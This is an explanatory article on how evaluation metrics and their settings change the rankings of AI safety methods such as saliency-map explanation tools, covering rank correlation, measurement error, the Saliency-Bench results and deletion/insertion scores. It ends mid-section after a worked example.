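# How the choice of evaluation metric changes the ranking of AI safety methods

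## What a ranking of safety methods is and why it can change

AI safety methods are techniques for understanding, testing or restraining AI systems. To find out which of several methods works best, researchers usually run them all on the same test material, score each one and sort them from best to worst into a ranking. They rank at least four kinds of method this way. Explanation tools estimate which parts of an input or of the model led to a particular output. In safety testing, attacks are prompts or procedures that try to make a model do something its developers trained it to refuse, so that developers can find and repair the weakness. Unlearning methods try to remove particular knowledge, such as private data, from a trained model and leave everything else in place. Detectors monitor a model's inputs, outputs or internal activity and raise an alarm at problems such as a harmful request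 or a false answer.

Decisions about which methods to deploy, fund or build on depend partly on such comparisons. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, note that benchmark scores shape adoption and research priorities. Google has added probes, small detectors that read a model's internal activity, to production versions of its Gemini models, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave lower priority to sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into separate features, partly because of a comparison that Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe. Funding was also an early reason for having benchmarks. In the late 1980s the US defence research agency DARPA was unsure whether the AI projects it paid for were making progress, so it moved researchers onto shared, concrete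 problems and scored their systems on unseen data. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, trace modern benchmarks to that decision.

Moritz Hardt argues in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that benchmarks produce rankings more than scores, because the order of models tends to carry over from one dataset to another and the scores do not. His argument concerns changes of dataset, but researchers have documented safety rankings that changed when the metric changed, both for saliency maps (drawings of which parts of an image mattered to a model) and for attacks on language models.

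### The property, the metric and its settings

People usually want an explanation tool to be faithful, meaning that its explanations accurately reflect what the model actually did. Nobody can observe faithfulness directly, but a researcher can delete the words that the tool marked as important and see whether the model changes its answer. Repeating this test over many inputs produces a score for the tool. A rule that turns a method's outputs into a score is called a metric.

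Any such rule involves choices, called metric settings. The researcher must decide how many words to delete, whether to replace each with a blank or a random word, and how far the model's confidence must fall before the deletion counts as having had an effect. A detector's alarm threshold is also a metric setting, as is the number of tries an attack gets at each request. The settings are part of the metric, so a researcher who deletes five words and a colleague who deletes ten are using different metrics, even if their papers give the metric the same name.

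A benchmark combines a metric with test material. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) distinguish four things: the phenomenon a benchmark is meant to measure, the task that stands for it, the metric that scores the task, and the claim based on the result. In GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. A model could reason correctly and still lose the point by writing its answer in the wrong format.

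Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, put an explicit definition between the property and the metric. Suppose someone wants to know how much text a model produces that demeans social groups. They first have to decide which groups to include and what demeaning text looks like. One possible definition lists linguistic patterns, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. Only then do they decide whether sociolinguists, members of the groups, or crowdworkers with a set of instructions will do the counting. People can object to the definition, which Wallach and colleagues call a conceptual debate, or accept the definition and object to the counting, which is an operational debate. A definition can be precise and still be irrelevant to the property. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, imagine defining undesirable behaviour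 as any response that contains the word "hibiscus", which has nothing to do with safety even though anyone could apply the definition without error.

A ranking by itself therefore only shows how the methods scored. Freiesleben and Zezulka write the step from measurements to a further conclusion as M(F) ∧ A → I, meaning that the measurements M of a set of models F support an inference I only together with further assumptions A. To infer that one explanation tool is more faithful than another, we would have to assume, among other things, that the deletion test tracks faithfulness and does so equally well for both tools. If two metrics rank the tools in opposite orders, either at least one metric fails to meet these assumptions or the two metrics do not measure the same property.

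### Comparing two rankings

The table below gives invented results for four explanation tools, each run on the same 100 inputs. The deletion score is the percentage of inputs on which the model changes its answer when the words the tool marked are removed. The keep-only score is the percentage on which the model keeps its original answer when it is given only the marked words. Higher is better on both.

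| Tool | Deletion score | Rank by deletion | Keep-only score | Rank by keep-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | 1 | 71 | 2 |
| B | 58 | 2 | 78 | 1 |
| C | 41 | 3 | 55 | 3 |
| D | 30 | 4 | 40 | 4 |

A ranking reversal occurs when one method scores better than another under one metric and worse under a second, as when tool A beats tool B on the deletion score but loses to it on the keep-only score. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines this formally for single explanations. It calls two measures of faithfulness "rank-non-equivalent" if, for at least one model and one input, they put at least one pair of explanations in opposite orders. Because a single case is enough, two metrics can be rank-non-equivalent and still rank all the tools in a particular comparison the same way.

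Kendall's tau summarises how far two whole rankings agree. It runs through every pair of methods and checks whether both metrics put the pair in the same order:

tau = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs

Four tools make six pairs. The two rankings agree on five of them and disagree on A–B, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Tau ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for opposite ones. Without ties, the share of pairs that agree is (1 + tau)/2, so a tau of 0.8 means that 90% of pairs agree. *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) incorrectly describes a tau of 0.8 as 80% agreement.

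With so few methods, a tau of 0.67 is also weak evidence that the metrics are related. Four methods can be ranked in 24 ways, and four of those rankings have a tau of at least 0.67 with any given ranking. Two unrelated rankings would therefore agree at least this well one time in six.

A tied pair counts as neither an agreement nor a disagreement. The plain formula, tau-a, keeps tied pairs in the denominator, which brings the result closer to zero. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends tau-b where ties are meaningful, because it reduces the denominator to allow for them. If one metric tied B with C and otherwise matched the other metric exactly, tau-a would be 5/6, or 0.83, and tau-b would be 5/√(6 × 5), or 0.91.

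Spearman's correlation, often written as the Greek letter rho, uses the distance each method moves. Without ties, one takes the difference d between a method's two ranks, squares it, adds up the squares, and computes

rho = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of methods. In the table, A and B each move by one place, so the sum is 2 and rho is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. The squaring makes one long fall count for more than several short moves. Take ten methods, and let the first fall to fifth place while the other nine keep their order. Four pairs now disagree, and tau is 0.82. Four separate swaps between neighbours would also produce four disagreeing pairs and the same tau. Rho tells the two situations apart: it is 0.88 after the long fall and 0.95 after the four swaps.

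Neither tau nor rho shows where in the ranking the changes occur. If ten methods keep their order except that the top two change places, tau is 43/45, or 0.96, and rho is 0.99. Most readers would call those rankings nearly identical, yet anyone who deploys only the top method will deploy a different one. *Enforcing Katz and PageRank Centrality Measures in Complex Networks* (2024), a paper on network analysis, gives an example with ten items and three swaps between neighbours, all below first place. Tau is lower, at 0.87, even though the top item is the same.

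For this reason, some researchers use measures that give more weight to the top of the ranking. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) uses a weighted tau, in which a method's weight can be one divided by its rank or can drop to zero below the top three. *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* suggests top-k agreement, the overlap between the top k methods in each ranking, when the aim is to find the best methods. The plain tau is still better for checking whether the metrics agree across all the methods.

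### Three reasons for a disagreement

Two metrics may rank methods differently because they measure different things, because one measures the intended thing with error, or because the gap between the methods is no larger than chance would produce. Any of these could result in the same table of scores.

Two metrics of an explanation's faithfulness can measure different things. The deletion score measures whether the model's answer depends on the marked words, and the keep-only score measures whether those words suffice for the answer. Suppose a film review uses the word "terrible" twice and a model classes it as negative. A tool that marks only the first "terrible" does well on the keep-only test, since one "terrible" is enough for a negative verdict, but fails the deletion test because the second one is still there. If a review reads "not bad", a tool that marks only "not" passes the deletion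 test, because the remaining "bad" flips the verdict. It does poorly on the keep-only test because "not" alone gives the model very little evidence for a verdict. Both metrics are correct in both cases. Shanklin and colleagues attribute such differences to the explanation itself, which marks some words without specifying what it claims about them. They distinguish this from a deeper dispute over the concept of faithfulness, in which one side holds that a faithful explanation must match the model's internal computation and the other that it need only predict what happens when the words are removed.

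Chouldechova and colleagues draw a comparison with medicine. If more patients survived two years on a new treatment than survived three years on the old one, that would not show that the new treatment is better. Both counts might be accurate, and a larger trial would not make them comparable.

Error is a different problem. The same paper works through what happens when a judge, the rule or model that decides whether an attack succeeded, is imperfect. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The success rate one should expect to measure is

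TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues consider two systems on which attacks truly succeed half the time (α = 0.5), and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. On the first system, the judge recognises 90% of successful attacks and wrongly counts 30% of failed ones as successes, so the expected measured success rate is 0.60. On the second, those shares are 76% and 16%, so the expected rate is 0.46. The systems are equally vulnerable, but the first looks more vulnerable because the judge overcounts successes on it and undercounts them on the second.

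The formula implies that error doesn't necessarily change a ranking. If every method had the same TPR and FPR, with TPR higher than FPR, a method with a higher true rate would always have a higher expected measurement, even if every score was wrong. Error can reverse the ranking when these rates differ between methods, and an overall accuracy figure for a judge or metric doesn't show whether they do.

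Chance is the simplest explanation for a change in ranking, and in small comparisons it is often sufficient. In *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ask how much of a gap between 0.39 and 0.42 reflects a real difference and how much is noise. The same question applies to tools A and B. With 100 inputs, the standard error of the difference between 62% and 58% is about 7 percentage points, if the two sets of results are treated as independent. For 71% against 78%, it is about 6. The gaps are 4 and 7 points, and neither reaches two standard errors, the usual rough threshold for treating a difference as real. If A and B were equally good on both metrics, chance would decide which tool each metric ranked first. The two metrics would then disagree about half the time, provided that chance affected them independently.

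Noise also limits how strongly two metrics can correlate. Xiao and colleagues define a metric's reliability as the share of the variation in its scores that comes from real differences between the systems under test. On average, the ordinary correlation between two metrics' scores cannot exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Even if two metrics measure exactly the same property, reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7 would limit their average correlation to about 0.75.

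### Telling the reasons apart

Chance is the easiest of these to test, so it makes sense to test it first. With 2,500 inputs instead of 100, the standard errors above would shrink to a fifth of their size, and gaps of 4 and 7 points would be hard to attribute to luck. Because the tools run on the same inputs, comparing them input by input will usually give a more precise answer still. When the metric is partly random, as when a language model does the scoring, Xiao and colleagues propose scoring the same outputs twice and correlating the results. If a reversal disappears after these checks, chance is enough to explain it.

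A reversal that persists is harder to interpret, because the correlation between the metrics cannot explain it. Desai and colleagues point out that a low correlation between two reasoning benchmarks might mean that one or both are bad tests, or that they rest on different but equally legitimate ideas of reasoning. The social sciences have two standard checks for this: measures of the same concept should correlate strongly (convergent validity), and measures of different concepts should correlate less (discriminant validity). Both checks are useful, but in their traditional form they assume that someone has already validated one of the measures, and Desai and colleagues observe that this is true of few if any AI benchmarks. High agreement between two metrics doesn't prove that they are valid either, since both can share the same fault.

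When metrics rank methods differently, an external criterion, meaning evidence independent of those metrics, can show which ranking is right. Measurement theorists have long called the corresponding test criterion validity, which *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) defines as whether a score correlates with an external criterion of the thing one wants to measure.

Metrics can be checked against known ground truth. A researcher might train a model to rely on one particular cue, then see which metric gives better scores to the tools that mark that cue. For attacks, an expert could rule on a sample of responses, and the judge whose verdicts better match those rulings across all the attacks would be more credible. Metrics can also be checked against performance on the real task. *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* compares a metric's ranking with a ranking by usefulness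 in the decisions people would actually base on the outputs.

An outside criterion can also be poor. A planted cue may be much easier to find than anything a model learns by itself. Xiao and colleagues point out that human ratings, which researchers often treat as the gold standard, have problems with consistency and reproducibility. Wallach and colleagues add that a measure well supported by evidence in one context may not be valid in another.

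When two metrics measure different things, such evidence cannot make one ranking correct for every purpose, so the choice between them depends on the use. Shanklin and colleagues consider a US lender that refuses someone credit. By law, the lender must state the principal reasons, and these must accurately describe the factors it scored. This requirement supports some ways of measuring faithfulness over others, but Shanklin and colleagues find that it leaves part of the choice open.

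## Pointing game against overlap: scoring where a model looks

A saliency map gives each pixel or region of an image a value for how much it mattered to a model's output. Software usually draws these values as a heatmap over the image. People use the maps to check that a classifier responds to the right thing. If a model labels a scan as cancerous, for example, the map should highlight the lesion and not a smudge left by the scanner. To score a map, researchers have a person mark the object in the image with a box or an outline, then compare the map with the marked region.

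There are three common ways to make the comparison. In the formulas below, S_i is the map's value at pixel i, and M is the set of pixels inside the marked region.

The pointing game uses only the highest pixel of each map. An image counts as a hit if that pixel lies inside M and as a miss if it does not:

pointing game = hits / (hits + misses)

The energy-based pointing game (EPG) uses every positive value. It is the share of the map's positive attribution that falls inside the marked region:

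EPG = (sum of S_i⁺ over pixels in M) / (sum of S_i⁺ over all pixels)

Here S_i⁺ equals S_i where S_i is positive and zero elsewhere. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a review of explanation tools for object detectors, describes EPG as more fine-grained than the original pointing game.

Intersection over union (IoU) measures overlap. The researcher picks a threshold θ, keeps the set B of pixels whose value exceeds it, and divides the area that B and M share by the area they cover together:

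IoU = |B ∩ M| / |B ∪ M|

Mean IoU is the average over all images. The threshold is a metric setting.

### Three maps of one dog

Suppose a photograph is divided into 100 squares, with a dog filling 20 of them. Map A puts 1.0 on the dog's nose, 0.6 on three neighbouring squares of its face, and zero everywhere else. Map B puts 0.8 on all 20 dog squares, 0.6 on four squares of grass beside the dog, and 1.0 on a street lamp in the corner. Map C puts 1.0 on the nose, 0.9 on the rest of the dog, and 0.4 on every background square.

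| Map | Pointing game | EPG | IoU, threshold 0.5 | IoU, threshold 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | hit | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| B | miss | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| C | hit | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

Map A beats map B in the pointing game because its highest pixel is on the dog, while B's is on a bright lamp. Map B has the higher IoU because it covers the whole dog, most of which A leaves out. Map C has a perfect IoU at a threshold of 0.5. At 0.3 the haze also passes the threshold, so the selected region becomes the whole photograph and the IoU falls to the dog's share of it, 20 squares out of 100.

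That last figure matters because a map with no information can score well when the marked region is large. A uniform map has an EPG equal to the region's share of the image, and the same IoU if its value exceeds the threshold. *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which applies similar metrics to classifiers of electrical faults, notes that high scores are trivial to achieve when a disturbance fills almost the whole signal.

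Pointing game scores also depend on a setting that is easy to miss, the rule for handling ties. The attribution methods LIME and KernelSHAP usually divide an image into patches and give each patch a single value, so all the pixels in the top patch tie for highest. According to *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), the usual tie rule favours such coarse maps. Drawing one pixel from those tied for highest removes most of both methods' advantage and lowers LIME's score from 0.897 to 0.693.

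All three metrics compare the map with the place where a person sees the object, so they also depend on the assumption that the model looked there. *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020) uses ducks as an example of how this can fail. Photographs of ducks show water more often than they show the duck's feet, so a classifier may learn that water is better evidence of a duck than feet are. A faithful map of that classifier would highlight the water and score badly on all three metrics. Researchers therefore often say that these metrics measure alignment with human annotations, and keep the word "faithfulness" for tests of what the model used.

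### Six methods on eight datasets

*Saliency-Bench* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared six attribution methods on eight datasets, using two image classifiers, ResNet-18 and VGG-19. GradCAM and its variant GradCAM++ use one of the classifier's last layers, where the image is reduced to a coarse grid, and produce smooth blobs. Integrated Gradients and InputXGradient estimate how sensitive the output is to each pixel, which gives detailed but noisy maps. Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the classifier's score drops. RISE hides many random parts of the image and averages the effects.

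The table below shows which method ranked first on each dataset with ResNet-18. The last column gives Kendall's tau between the two full rankings, calculated from the scores in the paper's results table.

| Dataset | First by mean IoU | First by pointing game | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender-XAI (men and women) | Integrated Gradients | RISE | 0.07 |
| Environment-XAI (natural and urban scenes) | RISE | GradCAM | −0.47 |
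| Disease-XAI (lung nodules) | Occlusion | Occlusion | 0.73 |
| Cancer-XAI (pancreatic tumours) | RISE | RISE | 0.73 |
| Security-XAI (X-rays from security checks) | Occlusion | GradCAM | 0.33 |
| Pet-XAI (cats and dogs) | RISE | RISE | 0.73 |
| Action-XAI (human actions) | RISE | RISE | 0.73 |
| Object-XAI (everyday objects) | RISE | Integrated Gradients | 0.60 |

The top-ranked method differs between the two metrics on four of the eight datasets, and on five with VGG-19. The disagreement is largest on Environment-XAI, where the ResNet-18 scores are as follows.

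| Method | Mean IoU | Rank | Pointing game | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.543 | 1 | 0.362 | 4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.536 | 2 | 0.281 | 6 |
| InputXGradient | 0.457 | 3 | 0.301 | 5 |
| Occlusion | 0.381 | 4 | 0.460 | 2 |
| GradCAM | 0.366 | 5 | 0.478 | 1 |
| GradCAM++ | 0.363 | 6 | 0.422 | 3 |

Six methods make 15 pairs, and the two metrics put only four of those pairs in the same order. Both rank RISE above Integrated Gradients and InputXGradient, and both rank Occlusion and GradCAM above GradCAM++. The other 11 pairs are reversed, so tau is (4 − 11)/15, or −0.47. Nine of those 11 are reversed because the top three methods by IoU are the bottom three in the pointing game. The same split appears with VGG-19, where tau is −0.33.

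On Security-XAI, the two metrics disagree only about where to rank GradCAM. It has the lowest mean IoU of the six methods (0.124) and the highest pointing-game score (0.698), while the other five are in the same order on both metrics. This is probably because GradCAM's maps are coarse. The middle of a highlighted region can fall on a forbidden item while the region covers much of the luggage around it. The VGG-19 results give some support to this explanation. With that classifier, GradCAM and GradCAM++ take the top two places in the pointing game and the bottom two by IoU, and tau for the dataset drops to −0.60.

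On almost all the other datasets, the metrics disagree mainly about Integrated Gradients. On Disease-XAI, Cancer-XAI, Pet-XAI, Action-XAI and Object-XAI, every pair of methods they rank differently includes it. On Gender-XAI, it ranks first by IoU and last in the pointing game. A noisy map could produce this result if much of its attribution fell on the person but its highest pixel fell on an edge elsewhere in the image. However, that doesn't explain Object-XAI, where Integrated Gradients has by far the best pointing-game score.

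The correlations that Zhang and colleagues report between the metrics don't show whether the metrics rank methods alike, because each was calculated within a single method. Each shows only whether the cases on which that method does well by IoU are also the cases on which it does well in the pointing game. With ResNet-18, the highest correlation between IoU and the pointing game is 0.85, for Integrated Gradients, the method that the two metrics most often place differently. The paper's written summary is also an unreliable guide to the ranking. It says GradCAM tends to do better than the other methods on the two medical datasets, but in the results table GradCAM is last by IoU and fifth in the pointing game on both.

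Chance can explain some of these rankings but not others. The researchers kept 15% of each dataset for testing. Cancer-XAI has only 361 scans, which leaves about 54 for testing, so each scan is worth almost 2 percentage points in the pointing game. RISE, Occlusion and InputXGradient score within 1.3 points of each other on that dataset, so their order means very little. On Security-XAI, which has about 1,300 annotated test images, GradCAM leads Occlusion by 5.6 points, or about three standard errors if we treat the two sets of results as independent. On Environment-XAI, which has roughly 460 annotated test images, GradCAM leads Integrated Gradients by 20 points, or about six standard errors.

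The threshold is a more serious worry. The paper's definition of mean IoU gives it only as a symbol, θ. If the same θ keeps a small part of one method's map but most of another's, IoU partly measures how each method spreads its values. Integrated Gradients has a higher mean IoU than GradCAM on all eight datasets with both classifiers. An earlier comparison by Choe and colleagues, which needs no threshold, suggests the opposite ranking.

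Saliency-Bench cannot settle which ranking is right, because nobody knows which pixels these classifiers relied on. It can support choosing between the rankings according to how the maps will be used. The pointing game tests whether the peak of the map is in the right place, which is what somebody needs to see at a glance what a classifier is looking at. IoU is the better guide for cutting the object out of the image, because the extent of the map matters there.

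### Training a classifier to look at the object

The same conflict arises when researchers use these metrics to choose a training method. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, trained classifiers to name the objects in an image and, at the same time, to produce saliency maps that fall on those objects. The total loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, was

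L = L_class + λ × L_loc

where L_class penalises wrong labels, L_loc penalises maps that stray from a box drawn around the object, and λ sets the balance between them. They tried four versions of L_loc on two standard image collections, PASCAL VOC 2007 and MS COCO 2014. Two of the versions matter here.

The Energy loss is simply −EPG. The L1 loss first divides the map's positive values by the highest one, so that they run from 0 to 1, and then takes the average distance from the box:

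L1 = average over all pixels of |M_i − Ŝ_i|

M_i is 1 inside the box and 0 outside it, and Ŝ_i is the rescaled value.

The Energy loss gave the best trade-off between EPG and classification accuracy on both collections and for every type of network tested. With few exceptions, the L1 loss gave the best trade-off between IoU and accuracy. The choice of training method therefore depends on which metric is used.

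This follows from the formulas. The L1 loss reaches zero only when the map is 1 everywhere in the box and 0 everywhere outside, and such a map has a perfect IoU at any threshold between 0 and 1. The Energy loss reaches its minimum as soon as all the attribution is inside the box, even if it sits on one pixel. If we treat the dog's 20 squares as the box, map A from the earlier example has an EPG of 1.00 and an L1 loss of 0.172, and map B has an EPG of 0.82 and an L1 loss of 0.074. Training with the Energy loss therefore pushes a classifier towards maps like A, while training with L1 pushes it towards maps like B. Each loss did well on the metric it resembles, and the Energy loss optimizes EPG directly, so neither result is a measurement error.

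A box usually includes some background in its corners, though, and the L1 loss pushes the map to fill those corners too. Rao and colleagues had precise outlines for some of the VOC test images, so they could check how much of the attribution inside each box fell on the object itself. The Energy loss did better in every configuration. It was also less sensitive to careless annotation. When they enlarged the training boxes by up to 50%, the results barely changed with the Energy loss but got steadily worse with L1.

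These checks still score maps against markings, but Rao and colleagues also ran a test closer to an outside criterion, using a dataset called Waterbirds-100. In its training images, land birds always appear on land and water birds on water, so a classifier can get every training image right using only the background. In the test images, each kind of bird is equally likely to appear on land or water. A classifier that has learned to rely on the bird should do better on the unfamiliar combinations, whatever its saliency maps look like.

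The researchers used boxes for a random 1% of the training images. The table shows the percentage of birds that B-cos networks labelled correctly. These networks produce saliency maps as part of their computation.

| Training | Water birds on land | Land birds on water | All test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 43.4 (±2.4) | 37.2 (±0.2) | 68.7 (±0.2) |
| Energy loss | 56.1 (±4.0) | 40.4 (±1.0) | 71.2 (±0.1) |
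| L1 loss | 51.1 (±1.9) | 37.0 (±0.8) | 69.5 (±0.2) |

The figures for the two losses average four runs, and those for unguided training average two. Rao and colleagues report water birds on land as the worst group. Both losses help on that group, and the Energy loss helps more. If the spreads are standard deviations, the 5-point gap between the losses is a little over two standard errors. This suggests a real difference, but four runs are very few, and these four combine just two random seeds with two selections of annotated images.

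The paper's appendix weakens the case further. In this table, land birds on water have lower accuracy than water birds on land, and the L1 loss brings them no improvement. The appendix also covers two other types of network and a second layer at which to apply the guidance, making six settings in total. The Energy loss beats L1 in five of the six for water birds on land, but each loss does better in three for land birds on water. So even the outside criterion involves a choice of score, and one reasonable choice produces a draw.

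On balance, the evidence favours the Energy loss, and so the ranking by EPG, if the aim is to stop a classifier from relying on the background. The experiment compared ways of training a classifier, so it does not show that EPG is the better metric for comparing attribution methods. Rao and colleagues say that either loss could be the right one to recommend, depending on the use.

### Where to cut the map

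IoU needs a threshold, and the best threshold differs from method to method. A fixed threshold can give a low IoU to a map that ranks points in nearly the right order. *AffordAny* (2026) predicts which points on a 3D object a person could use for some action, such as pulling a drawer open. For one toaster oven, the predicted map had an AUC of 0.934, meaning that a randomly chosen target point outscored a randomly chosen background point about 93% of the time. Its IoU was still 0.000, because relatively few target points had values above the fixed threshold of 0.5.

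In the late 2010s, this problem misled research on weakly supervised object localisation, the task of finding objects with a classifier whose training labels identify what is in each image but not where it is. The standard method, class activation mapping (CAM), introduced in 2016, takes a saliency map from the classifier, keeps everything above a threshold and draws a box around it. CAM tends to highlight the most distinctive part of an object, such as a duck's face, so later methods were designed to spread the map over the rest of the object. Reported accuracy rose, for example from 49.4% for CAM to 62.3% for the best later method on a standard collection of bird photographs.

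Choe and colleagues found that most of the apparent progress was not real. Many papers had used a fixed threshold to draw the box, usually 0.2 after rescaling the map. A method that spreads its values more widely gets a bigger box at 0.2, and a bigger box is often closer to the whole object. CAM might have produced an equally good box at a lower threshold, but nobody had tested one.

The tuning was also unequal. The later methods had more settings, which researchers could only adjust by checking results against images with the objects already marked. Some researchers had used the test images to do this. Access to marked images can raise scores a lot. When Choe and colleagues trained a simple model directly on a handful of them per class, it averaged 75.7, well above every method in the comparison.

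To make the comparison fair, they gave every method the same marked images for tuning and the same 30 random trials of its settings. They also replaced the fixed threshold. They scored each method at its own best threshold where only boxes were available, and used pixel average precision, which summarises performance across all thresholds, where images had full outlines. Over three datasets and three types of network, CAM averaged 63.8. The best of the five later methods, Hide-and-Seek, averaged 0.2 points higher, and three of the five scored below CAM. A blob placed in the middle of every image, without using a model, averaged 52.3.

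The longer version of the study, Choe, Oh and colleagues' *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020), changed the metrics again and evaluated each classifier at the end of training instead of at its best point. CAM came first with 64.5, 1.4 points ahead of Hide-and-Seek. Kendall's tau between the two versions' rankings of the six methods is only 0.2, which isn't surprising because the top four methods in the first version were within 0.3 points of each other. When the researchers rescaled the maps differently, a method called CutMix moved 0.2 points ahead of CAM. The exact order changed each time, but the conclusion that none of the later methods clearly improved on CAM held up.

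They also identified the scoring rule as a cause, separate from the maps. Many earlier papers counted an image as a success only if both the box and the label were right. Hide-and-Seek raised classification accuracy by 2.8 points on average, so it could improve its combined score without locating objects any better.

The longer study also included attribution methods from the explanation literature. On the OpenImages dataset, CAM averaged 60.5 across the three networks and the best version of Integrated Gradients averaged 57.5, with CAM ahead on each network. This reverses the IoU ranking in Saliency-Bench, where Integrated Gradients scored higher than GradCAM, a close relative of CAM. The two results are not directly comparable, because the datasets and networks differ and Choe and colleagues smoothed the noisier maps before scoring them. Still, one would expect this contrast if the threshold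 in Saliency-Bench suited Integrated Gradients better than GradCAM.

Giving each method its best threshold overstates the accuracy users will get on new images, where they have no marked objects to tune it with. Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024), in *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, showed that accuracy drops considerably when the threshold is set from the image alone and the model is chosen using only class labels. They suggest having existing tools guess where the objects are and using those rough boxes to set the threshold, which in their experiments came close to the accuracy achieved with real annotations. *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* instead keeps as many of the highest-scoring points as the true region contains, so that every method marks an area of the same size.

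Scoring each method at its best threshold, or over all thresholds, shows which maps contain the most information about where the object is, while Murtaza and colleagues' protocol comes closer to measuring what a user would get. A fixed threshold is hard to defend for either purpose unless users will apply that same threshold.

### Whether the scores predict how well people do

A more direct outside criterion is whether saliency maps help the people who look at them. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) showed people an image with a classifier's label and confidence, and asked whether the label was right. Some participants also saw an explanation. The main study used 320 members of the public. About half judged everyday images from ImageNet, and the others judged photographs of dog breeds.

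Nguyen and colleagues then checked whether people were more accurate on images whose maps scored higher. For GradCAM on ImageNet, the correlation with accuracy was 0.22 for IoU and 0.21 for the pointing game. A third metric, which counts a map as correct if a box drawn around it has an IoU above 0.5 with the true box, had a correlation of 0.15. For GradCAM on dogs, and for the Extremal Perturbation method on both datasets, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07. The researchers concluded that the metrics poorly predict how useful a map is.

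Three limitations weaken this result. As in Saliency-Bench, the correlations are within one method, so they do not show whether the metrics would rank the methods correctly. They also cover only images that the classifier labelled correctly, and a map in the wrong place might be most informative when the label is wrong. Finally, only about two people saw each combination of image and explanation. An accuracy figure based on two answers is extremely noisy, and Xiao and colleagues' formula for reliability implies that this noise limits how high any correlation can go, so even a good metric could have produced a low correlation in this study.

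One group saw heatmaps from a program that outlines the most eye-catching object in a photograph and has no access to the classifier. These maps should do well on localisation metrics, but they can't explain anything about the model. On ImageNet, this group judged 72.1% of the labels correctly, compared with 72.6% for the GradCAM group and 73.9% for the Extremal Perturbation group, and the differences were not statistically significant. On the dog photographs, the order was reversed. The group with the eye-catching-object maps scored 61.7%, the same as participants who saw no explanation, while the GradCAM group scored 60.6% and the Extremal Perturbation group scored 56.7%.

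The best result on ImageNet, 76.1%, came from people who saw the three training images of the predicted class that most resembled the picture, rather than a heatmap. In a small follow-up with 11 machine-learning researchers, those who saw the similar images averaged 76.7%, and those who saw GradCAM maps averaged 68.0%. The pointing game and IoU cannot rank this kind of explanation because it produces no map to score.

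## Deletion and insertion scores: what replaces the removed part

The pointing game, EPG and IoU give a map a high score for matching human annotations, even if the model relied on something else in the image. Deletion and insertion scores test the map on the model itself. If a map identifies the pixels that led a classifier to predict "goldfish", removing them should quickly lower the classifier's confidence in that label, and adding them to an empty image should quickly raise it. *RISE* (2018), which introduced the attribution method of that name, also proposed both scores as a way to evaluate explanations without human annotation. They are now among the most popular faithfulness metrics.

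Computing a deletion score takes four steps:

1. Sort the pixels, or small patches of pixels, from the highest attribution to the lowest.
2. Replace the first few with something uninformative, such as black, and record the model's output for the class it originally chose.
3. Replace the next few and record the output again, and continue until nothing of the original image is left.
4. Plot the output against the share of the image replaced, and measure the area under the curve.

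A faithful map should make the curve drop early, so a small area is good. Insertion works the other way round. It starts from an image made up entirely of the replacement and restores the original pixels, beginning with the highest attribution, so a large area is good. If f is the model's output and the image has n parts, the scores are roughly

deletion = average of f(image with the top k parts replaced), for k = 1 to n

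insertion = average of f(image with all but the top k parts replaced), for k = 1 to n

Most image classifiers expect a full grid of pixels, so a researcher can't leave some out and has to put a fill value, which papers usually call the baseline, in their place. *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment* (Walker, Simon and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard choices as black for deletion and a blurred copy of the image for insertion. Grey, random noise or the image's average colour would be about as easy to defend.

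### A model with two inputs

The fill value can decide which attribution method wins even when the model is a simple weighted sum. Take the model

f = −x₁ − 3x₂

with x₁ = −4 and x₂ = −1, so that f = 4 + 3 = 7. Gradient-Input, the method that Saliency-Bench calls InputXGradient, multiplies each input by its weight. It gives x₁ a score of 4 and x₂ a score of 3, so x₁ goes first. The method called Saliency uses only the size of the weight, which is how strongly the output responds to a small change in that input. Its scores are 1 and 3, so x₂ goes first.

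The table compares removing an input by setting it to zero with removing it by adding random noise between 0 and 1, which averages 0.5. The outputs under noise are expected values.

| Fill | Method | Output at the start | One input removed | Both removed | Deletion score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Gradient-Input | 7 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Zero | Saliency | 7 | 4 | 0 | 2.0 |
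| Added noise | Gradient-Input | 7 | 6.5 | 5 | 5.75 |
| Added noise | Saliency | 7 | 5.5 | 5 | 5.25 |

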